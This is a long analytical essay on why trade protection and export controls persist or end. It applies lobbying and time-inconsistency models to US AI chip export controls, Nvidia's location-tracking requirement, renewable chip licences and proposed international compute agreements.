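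An industry without a lobby does worse than under free trade. With I at 0 and the other values as in the table, the tariff is about −1 per cent, so the government subsidises competing imports. If every industry had a lobby and every citizen belonged to one, the formula would give a tariff of zero, because any lobby's gain would come at the expense of the others.

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, estimated *a* from American import barriers in 1983. They found that the government's decisions gave public welfare a weight of 0.98 and contributions 0.02, which makes *a* about 49. The margin of error allows values from about 32 to 99. An earlier version of the study (Goldberg and Maggi, 1997) put *a* between 50 and 88. If *a* is 49, the tariff in the example is 3.8 per cent instead of 9.8.

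The high estimates surprised Goldberg and Maggi, but they were consistent with America's generally low trade barriers. On average, non-tariff barriers such as quotas and anti-dumping duties covered only 13 per cent of an industry's trade. The study used this coverage to measure protection, instead of tariff rates, because governments set tariffs jointly in trade negotiations and the formula describes a government acting alone. Coverage is a crude measure of strictness, since a generous quota counts as much as a severe one.

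The data also gave only weak support to the formula's prediction about z. Among industries with lobbies, those with more output relative to imports tended to have more protection, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, questioned whether the standard test can distinguish protection that lobbies buy from protection that governments give when imports surge. The estimates suggest that contributions have some effect, since Goldberg and Maggi could reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about public welfare, but the estimates are a poor basis for predicting the tariff on any particular product.

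### Why declining industries get the most protection

Governments tend to protect industries more as imports replace their output, whereas the formula implies that they should protect them less. In the example, the tariff roughly halved when z fell from 4 to 2. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007), in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, note that the most protected industries in the United States and Europe, including textiles, clothing, steel and shipbuilding, had been declining for decades. Even the American chip industry, which was growing, got protection mainly for memory chips, where it was losing ground.

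One explanation for why declining industries lobby more for protection depends on costs that a firm cannot recover once it has entered an industry. Suppose a steel mill costs $100 million to build and has no other use, and investors expect a return of $10 million a year. In a declining industry, existing mills earn only $4 million each. A tariff that raises their profit to $9 million attracts no new mills, so the existing owners keep the extra $5 million. In a growing industry, mills already earn $10 million. A tariff that raises this to $15 million attracts new mills, which compete until profits fall back to $10 million. Owners in the declining industry therefore have more reason to pay for lobbying.

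An older explanation is that governments want to prevent large losses of income. Another is that politicians care more about workers who might lose their jobs, whom they can identify, than about those who might get new ones. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud object that a government could help these workers through taxes and unemployment insurance without restricting trade. They also point out that real wages for American unskilled workers fell sharply in the 1980s, but only a small, well-organised share of those workers got protection. They concede that their own explanation can operate alongside the others.

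There is little direct evidence for their explanation. They cite unfinished research in which falling demand had no significant effect on lobbying by itself, but in some versions of the analysis it increased lobbying in industries where firms could not recover their investment. Trade law also makes the theory hard to test, because safeguards and anti-dumping duties require evidence of injury. A growing industry that lobbies hard may still get little protection because it cannot show injury.

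The theory fits most of the import cases. It can also explain why Nvidia lobbied hard over export controls, although hard lobbying by growing companies seems to contradict it. New competitors could not enter Nvidia's business quickly, so it could expect to keep most of the profit from additional sales. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud also argue that companies fight harder to avoid losses than to win gains. That fits Nvidia's campaign to keep selling a chip it had designed for China, but it less clearly fits the company's effort to win permission to sell the more powerful H200.

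### Why firms doubt a promised phase-out

Suppose cheap imports threaten the jobs of 1,000 weavers, and the government announces that it will not protect them. It expects 600 to find other work, but once they have left, it can raise the wages of the remaining 400 with a tariff. The tariff can no longer discourage those 600 from leaving, so the government has less reason to avoid it. If the weavers expect this, perhaps only 200 leave, and the government ends up protecting 800.

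*Discretionary Trade Policy and Excessive Protection* (Staiger and Tabellini, 1987) develops this argument formally. In its model, the government wants to help people who have lost income and takes no contributions from lobbies. It still provides too much protection, because it prefers one policy before people make their decisions and another afterwards. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

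Staiger and Tabellini (1991) tested the theory by comparing two kinds of decision. Presidents decide on safeguards after an industry has suffered, when many workers have already decided whether to stay. In the Tokyo Round, trade negotiations that ended in 1979, the government chose which industries to exempt from tariff cuts before the cuts began. The theory predicts that a government that decides early will give less protection to industries whose wage bill is large relative to their market, because protection there would keep more workers in jobs they ought to leave, and that a government that decides late will ignore this effect.

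The wage bill reduced protection in the Tokyo Round in one version of the analysis but had no significant effect in the others. It never significantly reduced protection in the safeguard decisions. Industries with higher wages got smaller exemptions in the Tokyo Round, but wages had no effect on safeguards. This is roughly what the theory predicts, but Staiger and Tabellini called their results "far from conclusive". The factors they considered explained at most 15 per cent of the variation in the Tokyo Round exemptions.

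Aaron Tornell's *Time Inconsistency of Protectionist Programs* (1991) applies similar reasoning to firms. A government protects a firm for five years so that it can modernise. If the firm has not modernised by the fifth year, ending protection would close its factories, so the government extends the term. A firm that expects an extension can avoid paying for new machinery. Tornell found that making the help conditional on investment does not solve the problem. A government unwilling to let the factories close at the end of the term may also be unwilling to close them over a missed investment target. The solar measures that took effect in December 2026 have a similar weakness, since they offer companies duty-free imports in return for investment in American factories.

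The textile quotas before 1995 and the solar tariffs fit this theory, but the other import restraints mostly don't. Harley-Davidson asked for its tariff to end early, and Bush ended his steel tariffs early. According to the 1991 study, safeguards that began after 1975 lasted about five years on average, so presidents evidently did not extend them indefinitely. But the study also found that industries that had petitioned before were usually more likely to win protection.

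A government that foresees this pressure may want a treaty to limit its own choices. Lobbies can compensate politicians for the immediate harm a tariff does, but nobody compensates them for the capital investors already put into the industry because they expected protection. Treaty limits ended the textile quotas and the solar safeguard on time, although the United States then protected solar panels under a different law.

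Foreign buyers can have similar reasons to doubt that an export policy will last. Chinese companies had reason to doubt it when Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200. A promise to keep exports open may therefore do little to discourage Chinese investment in alternatives.

### Who defends a change once it has happened

Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991) showed how voters can reject a reform that would benefit most of them. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud give a simple version of the argument. Suppose a reform would help an industry that employs 45 per cent of workers and hurt one that employs the other 55 per cent. Some workers would then change industries, leaving 60 per cent in the one the reform helps. A worker who starts in the industry it hurts has only a 15 in 55 chance, or about 27 per cent, of being among those who move.

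If every winner gains $1,000 a year and every loser loses $1,000, that worker expects to lose about $455 a year on average. The 55 per cent therefore vote against a reform that would leave 60 per cent better off. If the government imposed it anyway, the workers who had moved would know they had gained, and a majority would vote to keep it. The argument explains why existing restrictions survive and also why some reforms last once they take effect.

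China's textile exporters were in a similar position before 2005. The firms holding quota licences knew what they would lose, while many of those that later gained were not yet selling to the restricted markets. After the quotas ended, the new exporters had an interest in keeping trade free. However, the importing countries had agreed by treaty to end the quotas, so the argument explains support for reform in China better than it explains why the quotas ended.

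Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) finds that reforms last longer when they change institutions and lead people to invest in the new arrangement. Airline deregulation in 1978, for example, let new carriers enter and forced old ones to reorganise, which made it hard to return to the old rules. The American tax reform of 1986 created no comparable group of defenders, and Congress gradually added tax breaks again.

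The relaxation of encryption export controls in January 2000 resembles airline deregulation. Once banks and online shops used products with long keys, restoring the old limit would have disrupted their business as well as the software firms'. The Diffusion Rule is a less certain example, because broad opposition probably hurt it more than the lack of investment did. Nvidia's chips for China show that investment alone does not create support for a rule, since a company has reason to defend the rule only if its investment is worth more while the rule remains.

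### When an export control survives

Grossman and Helpman's formula predicts that organised exporters will receive a subsidy, never a ban, because lobbies want higher prices for what their members sell. An exporter without a lobby might face a small export tax, but Nvidia, IBM and Hughes were all well organised. The model leaves out any harm a buyer could do with the product, so it cannot explain why the United States restricted these companies' sales. A model of export controls must therefore include a security motive.

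If a is 49, politicians need $49 in contributions to accept a policy that costs the public $1. At that rate, the $5 million that Senator Banks says Nvidia spent against his bill could have bought a policy that cost the country only about $100,000. Both sides of the dispute over AI chips thought far more was at stake. Lobbying expenses are not contributions to politicians, and estimates of a from 1983 may not apply in 2025, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Nvidia's influence did not depend mainly on such spending.

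A simple condition can show how security, leakage and lobbying might interact. It is an illustration constructed to compare these cases, not a published or tested model. A control lasts while

V(1 − L) + kB ≥ kC

V is the control's security value if nothing leaks, and L is leakage. B and C are the control's benefits and costs to organised groups, and k is the weight officials give those groups relative to public security. In the table, V is 10, B is 1 and k is 2.

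| Leakage (L) | Organised costs (C) | Value of keeping the control | Pressure to end it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 10 | 6 | Survives |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 6 | Survives |
| 0.2 | 4 | 10 | 8 | Survives |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 8 | Ends |

In this example, the control survives if only leakage or only costs increase, but not if both do. An organised group of beneficiaries can still save it. If B rises from 1 to 2 in the last row, the value of keeping the control rises to 9, above the pressure of 8. The GAIN AI Act might have had this effect by giving American cloud companies priority over Chinese buyers.

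Whether a control survives depends heavily on k. In Grossman and Helpman's model, the government counts a dollar of profit for a lobby's members as a + 1 and a dollar for anyone else as a, so k is equivalent to (a + 1)/a. A k of 2 requires a = 1, but Goldberg and Maggi's estimate of a, about 49, gives a k of only 1.02. At that value, even the control in the last row survives, by 6.02 to 4.08. Either organised exporters have much more influence over export controls than lobbies had over American import barriers in 1983, or officials loosened the controls because they thought the security value was low or leakage was high.

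There is good evidence for the second possibility, and industry supplied many of the claims behind it. Computer makers forecast that fast servers would be sold in large numbers, and critics of the encryption limits pointed to foreign products. These claims made the limits on both computers and encryption look unenforceable. Nvidia argued that a ban helped Huawei, which would make the ban's security value lower or even negative. Some of these claims had merit, but V and L are not independent of lobbying, because companies with a large C also try to change officials' estimates of both.

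The condition also assumes that officials can end the control when they want to, but the computer and satellite statutes prevented them from doing so. A statute can therefore keep a control in place for some time after most officials think it costs more than it is worth.

### Explanations other than lobbying

Technical progress is the best alternative explanation for the computer limits, since it accounts for about half of their loosening after 1999. Progress also made 40-bit and then 56-bit encryption too weak to be useful. It had less effect on the satellite controls, which covered commercial communications satellites regardless of their performance. It cannot explain why the Trump administration changed its mind about Nvidia's H20 within about three months in 2025. The chip was the same, and Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to have made enough progress in that time to justify the change.

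Advances in AI software can make a fixed chip limit too loose. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a laboratory would need one twenty-seventh of the computing power for the same capability after three years. A Chinese laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could therefore train much better models over time. This would be a reason to tighten the limit, but the spread of faster chips gives manufacturers a reason to ask for a higher one.

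Changes in the perceived threat explain much of CoCom's history, from the long control list of the Korean War to the stricter policy after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They explain the computer limits less well. The US government raised the thresholds in July 1999, little more than a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons and two months after the Cox Committee's public report on China. There is also no sign that American officials thought China had become less dangerous before Trump allowed H200 sales. *Hard Then, Harder Now* adds that American politicians have an incentive to appear tougher on China than their rivals, so a control can become stricter even when the threat has not changed.

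Pressure from other governments can also end or loosen a restriction, as it did with Bush's steel tariffs and the encryption rules of October 2000. A foreign government can discourage purchases that Washington allows, as Beijing did with the H200.

Some economists think relations between governments explain import restraints better than lobbying does. A large country can make foreign sellers bear part of a tariff, because they may cut their prices to keep customers. It gains more from a tariff when imports surge, so a trade agreement may need to allow temporary protection at those times to stop members from breaking it altogether. Bown and Crowley (2013) found that import growth, import variability and the response of trade to prices mattered at least as much for temporary tariffs as the usual measures of political influence, which are industry concentration, employment and inventories.

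*Selling 'Protection for Sale'* objects that trade lawyers and policymakers almost never mention this price effect. The objection is serious if the theory assumes that officials pursue the effect deliberately, but less so if they simply respond to import surges. American safeguard law requires officials to consider such surges, which makes it hard to tell whether a president acted to lower foreign prices, help an injured industry or please a lobby. For example, the growth in Chinese clothing imports in 2005 gave textile associations a reason to lobby and also met the legal test for new limits.

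Export controls require a bargain with allies, who lose sales whenever they agree to a restriction. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the United States has more at stake than its allies in military competition with China, while European and East Asian countries depend more on trade with China. An American threshold for restricting exports may therefore be too strict for a Dutch or Japanese company even if neither that company nor Nvidia lobbies against it.

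## What tracking and verification technology changes

Jensen Huang admitted to senators that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China and traced them to "our customers' customers' customer", The Korea Times reports. An exporter usually knows its first buyer, but a chip may change hands several times after that. Newer technology could let officials track the chip itself. That would reduce leakage, but it would also end sales that weak enforcement had allowed, so a better-enforced control won't necessarily last longer.

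### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customs check | Whether a shipment matches its documents when it crosses a border | Where the goods go next |
| Screening by the exporter | Whether the first buyer is on a blacklist or has suspicious owners | What later buyers do |
| Post-shipment visit | Whether a machine is at its declared address that day | How the owner uses it, and where it is a week later |
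| Location verification | Whether a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Who is using it |
| Monitoring of rented computing | Which customers use how much capacity | Machines outside the monitored service |
| Renewable licence | Whether the owner still has permission to run the chip | Misuse that officials never learn about |

A recent case shows the weakness of checks made only at the time of sale. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to Alice Huang. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, then confirmed that the servers had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia. Customs papers for that first sale could have been accurate, but a visit or location check some months later might have shown that the servers had moved.

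Neither would have helped if the servers had stayed in Malaysia and a Chinese company had rented them. In that case, officials would need records from the data centre. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 technical methods by how close they are to use, and finds that cloud companies already keep many of these records for billing, such as the type of chip and the hours each customer used it. Software can also guess from power use and network traffic whether a customer is training an AI model, and has been right 95 per cent of the time in cooperative data centres.

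That figure is less impressive when large training runs are rare. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 computing jobs are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one warning in six will be correct. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who are trying to avoid detection.

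### How many chips smugglers take to China

In a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000. They relied partly on press reports because no official count exists.

Estimates of smuggling vary too widely to show whether the controls work. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that most assessments considered smuggling "relatively small and insignificant". That description would fit 10,000 chips but not 300,000. The middle estimate is about a sixth of the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved for companies with Chinese ties by May 2026. The comparison is rough, because few of the approved chips arrived and the smuggled ones probably included more powerful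 models. But it suggests that changes in licensing policy can matter as much as changes in smuggling.

Prosecutions show how chips are smuggled more reliably than how many. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) links to a summary of five American cases, in which prosecutors described relabelled goods, shipments through Southeast Asia and companies that looked legitimate. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At $25,000 each, that would be about 6,400 chips, less than 5 per cent of the middle estimate for 2024. On the same day, Trump announced that Nvidia would be allowed to sell the H200 to China.

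### What a small inspection staff can do

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2024 to license and police exports of all civilian goods with military uses. Nvidia earned that much in about a week from its less advanced chips in China during the three months to October 2026. In 2024, BIS had one export-control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Its inspectors also fell far behind on checks of computers in China in the 1990s.

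Random visits can still catch large diversions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives a formula for testing batches of chips that also applies to inspections. If inspectors check a fraction p of all chips and n chips are missing, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If they check 1 per cent of chips, they have a 10 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 10 chips, a 63 per cent chance for 100 and a 99 per cent chance for 500.

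Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, because a company needs so many chips to train an advanced model. But Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of a few chips. Inspections are therefore much better suited to preventing a secret training centre than to stopping a Chinese army unit from running a finished model.

### How signal delay locates a chip

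Location verification could check every chip far more often than an inspector could visit. The most developed method measures how long a signal takes to travel. For example, a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that only that chip can produce. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there or anywhere further north in China.

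The test gives only a maximum distance. Cables rarely run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay, so a chip that responds in 10 milliseconds may be only 300 km away. A slow response proves little by itself, because one that takes 50 milliseconds could come from Beijing or from a Malaysian data centre with a congested connection.

Accuracy matters more near a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a server there could show that a chip is outside China only if the chip responded within 1.5 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays might take up much of that time. A chip diverted from Europe to China would respond tens of milliseconds late, because a signal covers only 200 metres of fibre in a microsecond. Belfield writes that the delay would be "a few microseconds", which must be a slip, and the diversion would be much easier to notice than his figure implies.

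The method also depends on a secure signing key and an owner who keeps the chip connected. Officials have a reason to investigate a chip that stops responding, but a power cut can also cause this. Nor does the method detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, because the chip stays where the owner said it would be.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a requirement that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, use Fleet Intelligence, software that had been optional. According to EconoTimes, the software estimates a chip's location partly from signal delay. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia provides it free.

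TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's servers collects data and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. The program works with three generations of Nvidia chips, but only the two newest support cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and correctly configured. The H200 belongs to the oldest generation, so it lacks this feature.

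The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That is fewer than a third of the H200s that one vetted operator could have owned in Malaysia under the abandoned Diffusion Rule. Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins or how it will check locations during a government audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed a penalty for customers that refuse.

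The arrangement also relies on Nvidia to collect evidence about its own customers. If 500 chips at a large customer stopped responding, Nvidia would have to choose between reporting a valuable buyer and accepting an innocent explanation. A legal duty to report would make it riskier to accept the explanation.

### The Chip Security Act and the cost objection

The Chip Security Act would create such a duty. The Straits Times reports that chipmakers would have to track advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users. As of 4 December 2026, the act was pending as part of the annual defence bill.

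According to Eastland, the Commerce Department would require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring", whichever can prevent diversion to countries such as China. Location tracking by signal delay checks the chip itself, whereas an inventory system might rely on what the owner reports. If the final law leaves the choice to Commerce, companies that failed to stop the bill can still lobby the department for the cheaper option.

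The Semiconductor Industry Association has warned that the required technology is "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The article is an opinion piece by a former congressman who voted to tighten controls on satellite exports in 1998. He argues that Congress would repeat that mistake by requiring the technology, because foreign customers would choose suppliers without American conditions, as satellite makers chose parts free of American arms rules.

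It is now hard to defend calling basic tracking "infeasible", since the association's best-known member is requiring it. "Untested" is fairer, because Nvidia has published no error rate and 100,000 chips at willing customers are a poor test of how unwilling customers would behave. The cost depends on which technology the law requires. Software that runs on existing chips may cost the chipmaker little per customer, but secure hardware would cost more. Aarne and Petrie discuss security measures that add 5 to 10 per cent to the cost of a device, or $1,250 to $2,500 on a $25,000 chip.

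A tracking requirement could also help Nvidia against its competitors. Nvidia has a working tool and can spread the cost over millions of chips, while a small chipmaker would have to build a tool first. Nvidia may therefore come to defend the requirement even if it still opposes the limits on sales.

### Whether better tracking makes a control last

Tracking could reduce the number of sales that officials refuse. Suppose a Malaysian company wants 10,000 chips and BIS fears that a tenth of them will end up in China. Without tracking, BIS can approve the whole order or refuse it. With tracking, it can approve 2,000, check that they stay in Malaysia and then release more. Nvidia has a reason to support tracking, because it makes sales that BIS would otherwise have refused.

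Nvidia's recent statements are consistent with this bargain. Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia expressed confidence in Congress and the administration to limit which chips countries of concern can buy "and in what quantities", and to adapt those limits as technology advances. A limit on quantity still allows some sales, and a limit that adapts to technology would probably rise.

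But stricter enforcement also removes business that companies relied on. In early November 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Providers complained that this would hurt them. After the government's limits on remote access took effect on 19 November, Nvidia's sellers reportedly refused to sell to any provider that rented even one chip to a Chinese company.

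Leon, in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, summarises Financial Times and CNBC reports on the effects. Sellers had to find new buyers for thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7 per cent in a month. The account is second-hand, and prices may have fallen for other reasons. If the account is right, Asian data-centre owners lost money as soon as enforcement improved, and they now have a reason to ask their governments to object. Beijing has also threatened countermeasures.

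The same events may have created supporters of the restriction. The Asian operators began offering their chips to American customers at lower rents because they had lost their Chinese customers. An American AI company that saves 7 per cent on its largest expense gains from the restriction, although it may not realise that the restriction is the reason.

Tracking costs Nvidia little while demand for chips exceeds supply, because a chip it cannot sell to one cloud provider goes to another at nearly the same price. If supply catches up, Nvidia loses a sale for each customer it is barred from supplying. It accepted tracking during a political crisis and after a period of strong demand, so its present cooperation is weak evidence of what it will do when chips are plentiful.

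Better tracking probably helps a control survive if the same rule allows more sales to verified buyers. Under the survival condition from the case comparison, cutting leakage from half to a fifth strengthens the control unless organised costs rise by more than 1.5 points. Tracking that only closes markets could easily raise them by that much.

### Chips that stop without a renewed licence

A renewable licence would go further than tracking. The chip would contain a security processor that checks for a signed certificate at regular intervals, say every 90 days. If no certificate arrived, the chip would slow down or stop.

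A renewable licence changes who has to act. With an ordinary export licence, a Malaysian company that breaks its conditions keeps its chips running until American officials discover the breach, prove it and persuade someone to punish it. With a renewable licence, the chips stop working unless the company obtains a new certificate. The textile quotas ended in 2005 after a similar change in what happened if nobody acted.

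However, the new default would make a lapse very expensive. If the company had bought 50,000 chips at $25,000 each, refusing one renewal would idle $1.25 billion of equipment and disrupt any hospital or bank that depended on it. Officials might start renewing automatically to avoid that harm, as governments have done with some tariffs. The licence would still look strict in law, but how much it constrained the company would depend on whether anyone believed BIS would let it lapse.

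Smaller penalties might be more credible. BIS could refuse certificates only for chips that had failed a location check, or slow those chips by a fifth for a month. If officials are willing to impose such penalties, they may deter more violations than the threat of a shutdown that officials would not order.

Nvidia opposed the idea in August 2025, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The objection has merit, since anyone who stole the signing key could disable data centres around the world. Foreign buyers might also prefer Chinese chips to ones that let Washington turn off their computers, as buyers in the 1990s preferred encryption without key recovery.

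The technology would fit easily on a chip, but it is not ready. Ansari describes one design with 10,000 tiny security blocks spread across each chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. But the researchers Ansari cites found no working prototypes. They estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to put enough of the new chips into use. If work began in January 2027, widespread use would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips without the mechanism would keep running in the meantime.

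### An agreement among the countries that make chips

Belfield proposes an international version of staged access, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would have four phases. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry. They would then audit the registry at random and hold the last recorded owner responsible for any missing chip. In the third phase, chips would contain features such as location verification. Finally, members would refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that did not follow common safety rules for AI, as judged by a new International AI Agency.

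The agreement would need only a few active members, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps of chip production. There are many more nuclear suppliers, with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled item. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

Four of those six, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, might lobby to keep the agreement. They buy or rent out enormous numbers of chips and could meet the rules, while competitors in non-member countries would struggle to get chips at all. Nvidia and TSMC would lose customers in those countries, so their support would depend on whether members bought everything they could make. Companies that audit data centres would also defend the agreement, but they would be small at first.

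The most determined opponents would be rich countries that could afford large data centres but had no approved safety rules. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as examples. Both negotiated separate chip deals with the Trump administration in 2025 and would have good reason to try again. If one wealthy buyer got an exception, the others would ask for one too, as happened in CoCom.

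China's chip production also weakens the plan. Belfield thought it would take China years, if not decades, to produce comparable chips. The Townhall article says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The article argues against export limits, and Huawei's chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best. Still, those shipments are well above the 200,000 that the head of BIS gave as Huawei's maximum for all of 2025. If Huawei begins to export in volume, countries outside the agreement will have another supplier.

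### Whether bipartisan support kept the controls in place

Belfield expected the existing American controls to continue "for the foreseeable future" because both parties supported them. His paper is dated September 2024 but appeared online in July 2025, the same month Nvidia said the Trump administration had promised to license exports of its H20 chip to China.

He was right that the controls would remain in law, but five months later Trump allowed sales of the much more powerful H200. Members of both parties in Congress criticized such sales, but BIS did not need their consent. Support in Congress kept the controls from being repealed but did little to keep them strict.

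The prediction looked better by December 2026. BIS had put limits on remote access, and senators from both parties wanted tighter laws. According to Hendrix, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told anyone looking for bipartisanship, "you have found one". But the scandal around Huang contributed to the support for tighter laws, and a scandal protects a rule less reliably than an industry that gains from the rule every year.

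### Hardware guarantees that rivals could trust

An agreement that included China would need chips that both sides trusted. Aarne and Petrie propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a separate processor inside a tamper-resistant case monitors the AI chip. The processor could prove to another government that the chip had not been used in a prohibited training run, or prevent such use. An international body could set the rules, whereas the American government sets the terms of an American licence.

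Establishing trust in the design would be the hardest part. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the National Security Agency had deliberately weakened the Data Encryption Standard, the 56-bit method at the centre of the 1990s export dispute. One of their solutions is to use two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, and lock the device if the processors' outputs differ. International inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished chips.

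A government might defend this system because the system would restrain its rivals too. If the United States withdrew, for instance, it would no longer be able to monitor Chinese data centres. CoCom's members had less reason to stay, since they could hardly check on one another. The guarantees would add to chipmakers' costs but might reopen the Chinese market, so Nvidia could become one of the system's main supporters.

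Aarne and Petrie expect governments to monitor and renegotiate the technical thresholds that determine which chips the system covers. That is sensible when chips improve quickly, but companies would lobby at each negotiation, as American computer makers did in the 1990s. Moving the decision to an international body would make it harder for one country to reverse it suddenly. But it would also give an advantage to the company with the most technical experts, because officials from 50 countries would need help understanding the thresholds.

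### A global limit on computing

Other proposals would limit how much computing anyone could use for training. Ansari describes a plan by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine chip registries and licences with a cap on how many operations a chip could perform before it stopped. Barnett considers a regime in which governments ban training runs above a set size, move large clusters into monitored data centres and track all new chips. Companies could keep running existing models.

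A cap would create rents if governments divided it into quotas. Suppose each country received an annual allowance of computing and Kenya used only a tenth of its share. Kenya would gain little from its quota unless it could sell the rest, for example to an American company. If it could, it would have the same reason to defend the system as the small clothing exporters that the textile quotas protected.

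Companies that already owned the best models might defend a ban on larger training runs, since no newcomer could overtake them by using more computing power and they could keep charging for their existing models. Their support would help the ban survive, but it would be close to regulatory capture, and they would probably seek exceptions for their own research. Chipmakers would have less to gain because a laboratory that cannot train a larger model needs fewer new chips, although demand from people using existing models might replace some of those sales.

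Barnett lists the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, though he considers this influence reversible. He expects it to make society more dependent on AI and other governments less willing to accept inspections. Better algorithms would also force governments to keep lowering the global limit. Nearly every organised group involved supported raising the computer thresholds of the 1990s, but each cut in a global limit would take something away from companies that had adapted to the previous one.
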